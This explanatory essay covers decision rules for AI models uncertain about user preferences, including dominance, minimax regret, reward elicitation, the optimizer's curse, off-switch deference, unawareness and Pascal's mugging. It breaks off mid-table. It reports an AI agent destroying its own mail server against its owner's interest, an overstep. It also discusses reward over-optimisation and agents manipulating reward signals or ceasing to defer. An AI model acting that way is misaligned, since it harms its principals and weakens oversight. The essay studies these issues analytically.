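Suppose an assistant must book one of four hotels for a user who cares about location and quiet. It has a score from 0 to 10 for each hotel on each feature. The user's utility for a hotel is w × location + (1 − w) × quiet. The assistant knows only that w, the weight on location, lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Hotel | Location | Quiet | Utility if w = 0.3 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
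|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Country | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Park | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Station | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Statewise dominance applies here if each possible weight is treated as a state. The Park is better than the Station at every weight, so the assistant can discard the Station. Every other pair changes order at some weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so dominance cannot narrow the choice among the remaining three hotels.

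The assistant can rank more pairs once it knows more about the user.

| What the assistant knows about w | Pairs that dominance ranks, out of six | Hotels left |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | Central, Country, Park |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | 5 | Central, Park |
| Between 0.6 and 0.7 | 6 | Central |

In the second row, the assistant has learned that location matters at least as much as quiet. Cumulative dominance needs only this ordering of the weights. In the third row, the Central is worth at least 6 at every remaining weight, so it is at least as good as the Park and nearly always better. Learning about the user's utility has raised the number of pairs that dominance can rank from one to all six. None of the earlier verdicts changed, because a comparison that holds for every weight in a range also holds for every weight in a smaller range within it.

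### Averaging over utility functions

An expected-utility maximiser can treat the utility function itself as one more unknown. It gives each possible utility function u a probability P(u), works out the expected utility EU(a, u) of each option a under that function, and averages:

EEU(a) = Σ P(u) · EU(a, u), summed over the possible functions u.

Boutilier (2003) examines this quantity, known as *expected expected utility*. In the hotel example, utility is linear in w, so only the average weight matters. If all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are equally likely, the average is 0.5, and the Park scores 6 while each of the others scores 5. The Central would be the best choice only if the average weight were above 0.6, and the Country only if it were below 0.4. The assistant can therefore be quite wrong about the probabilities and still make the same choice as it would with the right ones.

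Boutilier's main concern is that the result depends on how the assistant represents each utility function. If only the weights 0.3 and 0.7 are possible, with equal probability, the Park averages 6 and the Central 5. Multiplying all the utilities for w = 0.7 by ten leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, but the Central then averages 36.5 and the Park 33. Such rescaling doesn't affect dominance, because dominance only compares options under one utility function at a time.

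To average the user's possible utility functions sensibly, the assistant needs to put them on a common scale. The hotel example has one because the weights sum to 1, so a hotel with two perfect scores is worth 10 whatever the user's priorities. But using this scale makes an assumption about the user that no choice between hotels could confirm.

The assistant can also use averaging to decide when to stop asking questions. If it knew w exactly, it would book the Central above 0.6, the Country below 0.4 and the Park in between, for an average utility of 6.25. Booking the Park without asking gives 6. If the time and annoyance of finding out w would lower the user's utility by more than 0.25, the assistant should book the Park without asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) makes the general point that an agent can safely ignore information when the burden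 of obtaining it outweighs its value.

He also describes an earlier method in which the assistant always asks the single question with the greatest expected value. This can mislead, as in the hotel example. Asking whether w is at least 0.5 is worth nothing by itself, because the Park is still a joint best choice after either answer, but the answer narrows down which question to ask next.

### Minimax regret

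An assistant that has no basis for assigning probabilities to the weights can use *minimax regret*. An option's regret under a utility function is how far it falls short of the best option under that function. The assistant finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which this is smallest. The Central's largest regret is 4, because it is worth 3 at w = 0.3, where the Country is worth 7. The Country does similarly badly at the other end of the range. The Park never falls short by more than 1, so minimax regret selects it, as averaging did.

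*Maximin*, a more cautious rule, picks the option with the best worst case. It also picks the Park here, but it can be too cautious. If one option is worth 3 or 10, depending on the utility function, and another is always worth 4, maximin picks the second, which gains 1 unit in one case but loses 6 in the other. Minimax regret picks the first.

Under minimax regret, oddly, a new option can change the assistant's choice even when the assistant does not choose that option. Suppose w is between 0.52 and 0.7. The Central's largest regret is then 0.8 and the Park's is 1, so the assistant books the Central. Now a fifth hotel has a vacancy, with scores of 4 for location and 9 for quiet. At w = 0.52 it is worth 6.4 and the Central only 5.2, which raises the Central's largest regret to 1.2. The assistant switches to the Park, although it has learned nothing new about the user, the Central or the Park.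 An assistant that averaged over equally likely weights would have booked the Central both times.

### Policies that might be best

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied minimax regret to agents that make a sequence of choices, modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). In an MDP, an agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward that depends on both, and moves to a new state with some probability. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), the agent knows the transition probabilities but knows each reward only to within certain bounds.

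Mathematically, this is the hotel problem with more features. Let f(s, a) be how often a policy leads the agent to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The value of the policy is r·f, the sum of all the products r(s, a) × f(s, a). The frequencies play the part of the hotel scores and the rewards play the part of the weights. If R is the set of reward functions that are still possible, and f and g stand for policies, then

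regret of f under r = max over g of (r·g) − r·f,

maximum regret of f = the largest value of this for any r in R,

and the agent chooses the f with the smallest maximum regret. If that smallest value is δ, no other policy can be better than the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function in R is the true one. An average over reward functions comes with no such guarantee.

Regan and Boutilier call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. This test is stricter than comparing options in pairs, which can leave some that are never the best choice, like the safe option worth 0.4 in the first section. If the true reward function is in R, an agent loses nothing by discarding every policy that fails the stricter test.

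*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010) reports how many policies are nondominated. For random MDPs with 64 states, the average was about 2 when the reward function had two unknown parameters, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The number of states mattered much less. With two parameters, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11.

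With only two actions per state, 64 states allow 2^64 policies, about 18 billion billion. Dominance therefore removes almost all of them, but it can still leave thousands and gives no way to choose among them. Many of the remaining policies differ very little in value, though. In larger MDPs with six parameters and 256 states, Regan and Boutilier could calculate minimax regret to within 2% using only 500 of the nondominated policies.

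### How many questions the user has to answer

In the 2009 experiments, the agent asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds. It chose which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of each reward's bounds by how often the relevant policies would collect that reward, so that it wouldn't ask about a very uncertain reward that no sensible policy would collect.

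Regan and Boutilier found that in random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reach a provably optimal policy. Fewer than 50 were enough for a nearly optimal policy, though the agent could not yet prove that it was nearly optimal. Most of the agent's uncertainty about the rewards remained when it finished, with the combined width of all the bounds still at 67.8% of its initial value.

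The saving was larger in a problem with more structure, where an agent divides computing resources between two servers. The agent asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. When maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68% of the combinations.

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) describes an agent that updates the set of nondominated policies as the user answers questions. Each answer shrinks the set of possible reward functions, so some policies that could have been optimal no longer can be, as with the Park once w was known to be at least 0.6. The agent discarded these policies and used the freed computing time to look for better ones.

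Regan and Boutilier tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, and calls a caregiver if the prompts fail. With 12 reward parameters, the agent found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. It needed about 12 questions to cut the guaranteed limit on regret to 20% of its starting value. An agent that kept its original list of policies needed almost 35 questions for the same reduction and never found the optimal policy.

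These are good results for a method that starts with dominance and then asks about whatever dominance leaves open. But the answers came from a program that knew the true rewards and never made a mistake. If a real caregiver gave one wrong answer, it could exclude the true reward function from R, and the guarantee on regret would no longer hold. The experiments compared minimax regret with maximin but not with averaging, so they provide no evidence that minimax regret does better than expected utility.

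### The optimizer's curse

Unlike an agent that uses only dominance, an expected-utility maximiser estimates the value of every option and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option then tends to be worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the agent picks the highest, which probably has a positive error. On average, the agent expects 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, from its choice and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 with ten and 3.2 with a thousand.

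The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated, shrinks when the options' true values are far apart, because errors then have less influence on which option ranks first. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this effect because the original ones came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern was the same.

The reply on behalf of expected utility is that the agent was not using expected utilities. A raw estimate ignores what the agent knows about options in general. Suppose that true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and that an estimate has an error variance of σ². If both are normally distributed, the expected true value, given the estimate, is

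m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

The correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, the least reliable ones most strongly. In the example with three worthless options, τ² is 0, so all three corrected estimates are 0 and the agent is not disappointed. More generally, each corrected estimate is the average true value of options with the same evidence, so choosing the highest no longer creates a bias. Smith and Winkler describe such methods as "disciplined skepticism".

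The correction can also change the choice. Suppose hotel quality has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. One hotel has a rating of 8 from a few reviews, with a standard error of 3, and another has a rating of 7 from many reviews, with a standard error of 1. The corrected ratings are 5.9 and 6.6, so the second hotel is the better choice.

All this depends on knowing m, τ and σ. An agent can estimate m and τ from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, both papers took this approach. If the agent assumes too large a τ, it corrects its estimates too little, and the option it chooses is still worth less on average than it estimated.

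Dominance reasoning avoids errors in estimated weights, but not errors in the feature scores. Suppose the hotel scores of 6 and 5 each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant has no other information about the hotels. The Park then has a 76% chance of being truly better than the Station on a given feature, a 58% chance of being better on both, and an 84% chance of having the higher utility with equal weights. An assistant that discards the Station because it is "dominated" is probably making the right choice, but should not treat that as certain.

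### Learned reward models

The most important current use of a learned utility function is training language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) outlines the common method. A language model writes pairs of answers, people pick the one they prefer in each pair, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

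The second stage is a search for high estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies. If the search goes far enough, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising, which is called *reward over-optimisation*. This requires errors that are larger for some answers than for others. When random errors are the same size for every answer, as in the normal model above, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, though the increase is smaller than the estimates suggest.

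Suppose the reward model scores ordinary answers exactly, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unusual answers are of a kind that the people comparing pairs never saw. They all have a quality of −2, but the reward model's error on them has a standard deviation of 2. With ten answers of each kind, the highest score averages 1.5 among the ordinary answers and 1.1 among the unusual ones, and the top-scoring answer overall is ordinary about two times in three. With a thousand of each, the averages are 3.2 and 4.5, and the top-scoring answer is nearly always unusual, so searching more widely gives a much worse result.

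Smith and Winkler's remedy would work here if the agent could tell which answers were unusual and how unreliable their scores were. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that a standard neural network predicts a single value with no measure of uncertainty. An agent that has only this value cannot tell whether a score of 4 is well supported or high by chance.

Their other criticism is that the people whose comparisons supply the data usually have to pick one answer, even if each answer is better in a different way and they cannot say which matters more. Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as having two utility functions and combining them with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. Suppose the hotel user's weight on location varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will usually pick the Park over the Central, but about one time in six her weight will be above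 0.6 and she will pick the Central. She always picks the Park over the Station. A machine that assumes she has one fixed utility function will treat her occasional choice of the Central as a mistake, when in fact her preferences are incomplete and she had to answer anyway.

### A feature missing from the list

So far the true utility function has always been among those the assistant considers. Suppose instead that the user needs step-free access, which the Station has and the Park lacks. The assistant has no score for access, so it discards the Station before asking any questions, and no answer about location and quiet will bring it back.

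With access scored 10 for the Station and 0 for the Park, and v as the share of the total weight that access should have, the Station is better whenever

5(1 − v) + 10v > 6(1 − v),

which holds for any v above 1/11. A feature with less than a tenth of the total weight is enough to reverse a verdict that held for every utility function on the assistant's list. Regan and Boutilier's test for nondominated policies has the same weakness, since it guarantees only that a discarded policy is not optimal for any reward function in R.

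Averaging fails as well, because every function in the average gives access a weight of zero. But an expected-utility maximiser can at least make a general allowance for features it has left out. If these add an independent random amount to each hotel's utility, with a standard deviation of 2, the Station has a 36% chance of being better than the Park. That estimate is crude, but it would give the assistant a reason to show the user both hotels before booking. Dominance reasoning establishes that the Park is ahead but ignores how narrow its lead is.

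### Acting, stopping or deferring

Showing the user a proposal before carrying it out lets her use knowledge that the assistant lacks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a machine would choose to do this in the *off-switch game*. The machine can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who lets the action go ahead or switches the machine off. Its only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it knows only in part.

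Suppose the user has a reservation at the Park and the assistant is considering switching it to the Central. The assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that w is 0.65, which makes the Central better, and a 10% chance that w is 0.55, which makes the Park better.

| | w = 0.65 (probability 0.9) | w = 0.55 (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: switch to the Central | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.40 |
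| Do nothing: keep the Park | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Defer to a user who makes no mistakes | 6.5 | 6 | 6.45 |

Deferring statewise dominates both alternatives, so the assistant does not even need the probabilities.

If the user sometimes makes the wrong choice, dominance no longer applies. Each mistake lowers utility by 0.5, so if she errs at rate q, deferring has an expected utility of 6.45 − 0.5q. This exceeds the 6.40 from acting alone only if q is below 10%, which is also the assistant's chance of being wrong when it acts alone. An assistant that was certain of the user's weight would gain nothing by deferring, and would do worse if she ever made mistakes.

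In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues proved results about when a machine that learns a person's utility from her choices should defer to her. With one utility function, deferring is always optimal if the machine is uncertain and the person is rational, and never optimal if the machine is certain and the person makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices each, a machine that used only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Machines that kept track of their uncertainty did defer, even when they only approximated it.

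The theory also covers a person with several utility functions and no fixed way of trading them off. The machine then has a list of utilities for each action and can compare the lists only by dominance. If the machine is uncertain, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, but whether deferring to a person who makes mistakes is dominated depends on the case.

Showing that a choice is never dominated is weaker than showing that it is always optimal. Suppose location and quiet are two separate utilities, with no weight to combine them. A user who accepts a change only when it is better on both would keep the Park, so deferring leads to (6, 6). Switching without asking leads to (10, 0), which is not dominated either. Dominance therefore permits the assistant to defer but does not require it, so a designer who wants the assistant to ask in such cases has to add a separate rule.

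The incentive to defer is also fragile. In the hotel example, deferring raises expected utility by only 0.05, so the assistant does better to act if interrupting the user would lower utility by more than that. Benavoli and colleagues show that when communication itself lowers utility, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. Uncertainty normally shrinks as a machine learns, whether or not it is learning the right thing. An assistant that has omitted step-free access from the features it considers will grow more confident about location and quiet until it stops asking the user, who would have told it that stairs were a problem. Training an agent to be neutral about when it is shut down aims to make it accept being stopped without relying on its uncertainty about what people want.

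## An agent that meets states it had not foreseen

The hotel assistant discarded the Station because its list of features had no entry for step-free access. An agent's list of possible states can have gaps too. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water, and the doctors did not know how the disease spread. Karni and Vierø (2010) tell this story in *Reverse Bayesianism* as an example of people learning that an act can have a consequence they had not thought possible.

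As far as the doctors knew, using the bowls statewise dominated not using them, because it meant fewer ants and nothing else seemed to depend on it. Their reasoning was valid, but their list of states was incomplete.

*Unawareness* means that an agent's model omits a possible state, action or outcome, which is different from treating it as improbable. If an agent gives a state a probability of 0.001, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely in that state than otherwise will raise the probability to about a half. If the model omits the state, which can happen even when it includes infinitely many others, the same evidence only shifts probability among the states it includes.

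Whether an option dominates depends on which states are listed, regardless of their probabilities. If the doctors had listed "standing water spreads yellow fever" with a probability of one in a billion, the bowls would no longer have dominated. In an expected-utility calculation, a state that improbable makes almost no difference unless the stakes are enormous.

Karni and Vierø construct states in a way that shows how much dominance depends on which states are listed. In their framework, a state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states.

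| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | good | good | bad | bad |
| Second act | good | bad | good | bad |

Neither act dominates the other on this full list. The first dominates the second only if the agent rules out state 3 and keeps state 2. Adding more acts and consequences doesn't create dominance on the full list, because for any two acts the list contains a state in which the first turns out worse. In this framework, one act can dominate another only if the agent has ruled out at least one state.

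### The catch-all state

Suppose option A has 1 more unit of utility than option B in every state on the agent's list, but 99 fewer in a state that is not on it. Dominance favours A, and so does expected utility, whatever probabilities the agent gives the listed states. An agent that does not suspect its list is incomplete therefore makes the same mistake under either rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a 2025 revision, describes unawareness as a challenge for every existing normative theory of choice. It distinguishes agents that do not realise they might be missing something from agents that at least suspect it.

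An agent that suspects a gap can add a *catch-all state*, meaning "something that is not on the list", and give it a probability e. The expected utility of A minus that of B is then

(1 − e) × 1 − e × 99 = 1 − 100e.

With a loss of 99, A has the higher expected utility only if e is below 1%. That threshold would be 10% if the loss were 9, and 0.1% if it were 999. An expected-utility calculation can therefore take the danger into account, but it requires values for e and the size of the loss, and the agent has little basis for setting either.

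According to the Encyclopedia, Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose estimating such numbers from past surprises. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(n + 2) after n decisions without a surprise. The agent would need 99 uneventful decisions to bring e below 1%, and even then its record would contain no information about how large the loss might be. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how an agent's choices can reveal both a belief about the chance of discovering unknown consequences and a utility for consequences it cannot yet imagine, but these two numbers can be coherent without being accurate.

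If A were as likely to gain 99 in the catch-all state as to lose 99, the two possibilities would cancel and A would stay ahead by 1 − e. A catch-all changes the decision only if the agent has some reason to expect surprises to hurt A more than B, such as A being hard to undo. The survey *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes models in which agents that are less aware of the relevant states more strongly prefer to keep their options open.

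*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case where this would have helped. An AI agent was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password, but instead it destroyed its own mail server, not realising that its owner would also lose the use of it. The paper compares this to the *frame problem*, the classic AI problem of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The language model behind the agent had probably encountered the relevant facts in training, so the agent may have failed to use them in its decision. Even without foreseeing that its owner would lose the use of the server, the agent could have noticed that changing a password is easier to reverse than destroying a server.

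Dominance can't make much use of a catch-all state, because the agent would have to know which option is better in a state it cannot describe. If the agent adds a catch-all to every decision, dominance will normally rank nothing. Stochastic dominance has the same problem, since option A's outcome in the catch-all state might be worse than anything option B can lead to. Both rules can still rank two options when one is at least as good as the other whatever happens. For example, a contract with a free right to cancel is at least as good as the same contract without one.

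### Revising beliefs when a new state appears

When an agent discovers a state it had not foreseen, it can add that state to its list of possible states. An agent using dominance then only has to compare its options in the new state, while an expected-utility maximiser also has to find new probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not provide these, because it works by ruling out possibilities the agent already had.

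Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the relative probabilities of the old states fixed. Suppose three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent gives a newly discovered fourth state a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink in proportion, to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, so the first state is still two and a half times as likely as the third. The rule does not determine the fourth state's probability.

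This lets the agent reuse its earlier calculations. In the first section, gamble C had an expected value of 6.3 and gamble A had 5.8. With the fourth state added, C's lead is 0.9 × 0.5 plus 0.1 times C's payoff minus A's payoff in that state. C therefore stays ahead unless it pays at least 4.5 less than A there. Karni and Vierø show in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) that the rule also holds for agents that satisfy weaker axioms than those of expected utility.

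Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then points out that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change of mind seems reasonable.

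Suppose you at first gave an affair a probability of 10% and a warm friendship 90%. You thought the visit and the lie had a 50% chance of happening if there was an affair and a 1% chance if there was not. After seeing both, you would give an affair a probability of 85%. If you then thought of a party, you might raise the 1% to 10%, which would lower the probability of an affair to 36%.

In another of their examples, a discovery divides old possibilities into finer ones. You are wondering whether the foreign film at a local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose films with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If you had thought the two genres equally likely, you would now think a thriller more likely.

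Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies. A defender could claim that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule does not apply. They find this ad hoc, and the rule would then rarely apply to ordinary changes of mind. A defender could also claim that you should already have inferred that the film was probably a thriller. They answer that you could not have inferred this before you thought of the difficulty of the language.

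A third reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then changes them through ordinary learning. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal model in which beliefs measured after a discovery can reflect both steps. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step is unmotivated, because nothing new seems to have prompted it. In the example above, a possible answer is that the original ratio of 1 to 9 never changed, and the second step reassessed old evidence in the light of a new explanation. But this reply makes the rule hard to test, since a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to the second step.

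Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages but divides them differently. He argues that a theory has to specify how the agent's set of possibilities changes before it can specify how probabilities should extend to the new set. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original rule to allow a discovery to rule out some old states.

The source of a discovery can matter too. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers cases where another party decides what to make the agent aware of. A seller who points out an obscure fault in a rival's product adds to the buyer's list of states, but probably has a reason for doing so. If the buyer keeps all the old probability ratios, the resulting beliefs may not account for the seller's incentives. An AI agent that reads web pages and messages from strangers is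 often in the buyer's position.

Keeping the ratios between the old states' probabilities fixed is a sensible default when a discovery has no bearing on those states. When a discovery offers a new explanation of something the agent has already observed, the agent should go back to the evidence, so it needs to have kept a record.

### Discovering new actions

An agent can discover an unforeseen state by arriving in it, but it cannot try an action it has never thought of. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study when an agent can learn to act well despite this. They add an *explore* action to the Markov decision process (MDP), the model of sequential choice from the previous section. This action leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know about.

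An agent that leaves discovery out of its model will never explore. If the best known action has a utility of 5 and exploring has a utility of 0, exploring is dominated, because its only possible benefit is new knowledge that the model does not include. The agent can see a reason to explore only if it recognises that it may be unaware of something.

Even then, exploring may not be enough. Let D(1, t) be the chance that the t-th attempt reveals a new action, given that exactly one remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. How well the agent can do depends on the sum of these chances over all attempts, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ….

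| Chance of success on attempt t | Chance that t attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.9^t | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)) | No number is enough |

In the first two cases, the chances of finding the action on each attempt add up to infinity, and the agent will find it eventually. In the third, which is Halpern and colleagues' example, they add up to about 0.64. The chance that all attempts fail is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three, and it never falls below 1/2. Suppose the known action yields a reward of r1 per step and the missing one yields r2. However long the agent explores, its expected reward per step is at most halfway between r1 and r2, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action yields.

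Halpern and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can come within some fixed distance of the best long-run average reward in every decision process consistent with what the agent knows. This proof assumes that there are undiscovered actions and that the highest possible reward is more than the known actions can achieve. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX can come as close as desired to the best long-run average reward, with any desired probability below 1. URMAX does not need the number of states or actions as input.

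URMAX gets the agent to try unfamiliar actions by assuming that they give the maximum reward until it has enough data on them. To find missing actions, the agent explores in each state until the discovery chances of its attempts there add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 10 states, a δ of 5% and a constant discovery chance of 1/10, the agent makes 67 attempts in each state before it stops exploring there.

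Learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, learning can take exponential time, so in practice the agent may never finish learning. Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as a favourable case, because the possible control settings can be reduced to a finite set and random trials then have a constant chance of finding a useful one.

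These results assume that the agent knows the chances of discovery, which raises much the same problem as choosing e for the catch-all state. They also assume that only the long-run average matters, so that a bad start eventually counts for nothing, and that exploring never does lasting damage. Neither of these last two assumptions would have been safe for the agent with the mail server.

### Learning from someone who knows more

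Random exploration is a slow way to find something that a person could point out. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), Innes and Lascarides describe an agent that begins with only a few of the relevant variables and actions and expands its model with help from an expert.

The expert mostly lets the agent learn for itself, but after a run of poor results may point out a better action, which the agent may not have known about. Advice can also reveal that the agent is missing a variable. Suppose the expert recommends fetching an umbrella on one occasion and going straight out on another. An agent with no variable for rain may see conflicting advice for two situations that look identical. It then asks what was different and learns about rain. Similarly, if situations that look identical give different rewards, the agent must be missing something that affects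 the reward.

The agent cannot go back and observe whether it was raining on earlier occasions, so Innes and Lascarides have it discard the old counts but keep the beliefs it formed from them. When it discovers a new variable, it gives 10% of its probability to models in which that variable has an influence and divides the other 90% among the old models in their previous ratios, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

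They tested the agent on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot has to buy coffee for its owner, preferably without getting wet. The full problem has six variables and four actions, but the agent started with one of each. The larger one, in which an agent shapes, paints and joins parts in a factory, has 774,144 combinations of state and action. There the agent started with one of the 14 variables and four of the 14 actions. In both problems, the agent learned to behave optimally, and it learned faster than a version that started from scratch after each discovery.

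When the expert was more tolerant of mistakes, the coffee robot usually never learned that it could fetch an umbrella. It already behaved well enough that the expert didn't interrupt, and the umbrella would have added little. This fits Innes and Lascarides's theorem, which guarantees that the agent's shortfall eventually drops below the expert's tolerance, but not that the agent discovers everything.

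The guarantee also requires an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, because the agent relies on that expert to learn what it is unaware of. A doctor in Panama could have asked every colleague in the hospital about the bowls of water without learning of the danger, because none of them knew about it.

### Carrying utility to new categories

The coffee robot receives rewards throughout, so it can find out how much a new variable matters. An agent whose utility function is written in terms of its original model has no such rewards to learn from. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as well-defined objects.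 De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, since the agent's *ontology*, or model of what exists, no longer contains the things its goal refers to.

One solution is to define the goal by a reward signal, which survives any change of model. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world, and an agent might manipulate it. He proposes translating the utility function instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out which old states it corresponds to, and with what probabilities. The utility of a new state is then

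U(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × U(old state), summed over the old states.

To find these probabilities, a program searches for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about actions and observations. De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and assigns a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and the new middle position about equally with the two old inner ones. The agent's goal was therefore still to stand at the right-hand end.

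If the four old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would have utilities of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. An agent that knew only the order of the old utilities could also rank the new positions. The middle one is like a coin toss between the second and third old positions, so it stochastically dominates the second and is dominated by the third. But if a new state corresponds equally to the best and worst old states, the agent needs cardinal utilities to compare it with a state in between.

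De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and available actions to stay the same. A deeper limitation is that the translation depends only on the two models' predictions, and people may care about a distinction that the old model had no reason to make. Suppose the hotel assistant adopts a richer model in which hotels with the same scores for location and quiet can differ in whether they have stairs. Hotels with and without stairs would correspond to the same old state and get the same utility, so dominance and expected utility would both treat the choice between them as a tie.

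## Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Expected-utility maximisation can go wrong even when an agent has a complete list of states, the correct probabilities and a utility function it fully endorses. If utility has no upper limit, an outcome with a tiny probability can outweigh all the others if its utility is large enough.

### The mugger and the coin game

In *Pascal's mugging*, a story the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Suppose the wallet is worth 5 units of utility to you, and you think there is one chance in 10^20 that the stranger is honest. If the reward is worth R, handing over the wallet has an expected utility of R/10^20 − 5. This is positive for any R above 5 × 10^20, so an expected-utility maximiser will hand over the wallet if the stranger promises enough.

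Larger promises may be less believable, but that is a reason to refuse the stranger only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows. If a promise ten times as large is half as credible, each tenfold increase multiplies the expected reward by five, and a large enough promise justifies handing over the wallet. Expected-utility theory doesn't require the probability to fall fast enough to prevent this.

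The *St. Petersburg game*, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, needs no stranger. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore give up a sure 100 for a ticket, although the ticket pays more than 100 only one time in 64.

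If utility is the square root of the payoff, the ticket's expected utility is only about 2.41, the same as the utility of a guaranteed payoff of 5.83. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The organiser can find prizes that make expected utility infinite for any utility function without an upper limit.

Similar reasoning comes up in real decisions. Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. As Tarsney points out, raising the chance of such a future by 10^−30 would be worth 10^22 lives in expectation, far more than any project with a certain benefit could save. He thinks an agent may reasonably choose the long shot but shouldn't be rationally required to.

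### Choosing by dominance alone

Almost every decision theory rules out choosing a stochastically dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as likely to reach each level of payoff. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it.

His theory often gives a verdict where expected value fails.

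| Choice | Expected value | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A sure 100, or a St. Petersburg ticket | The ticket | Either |
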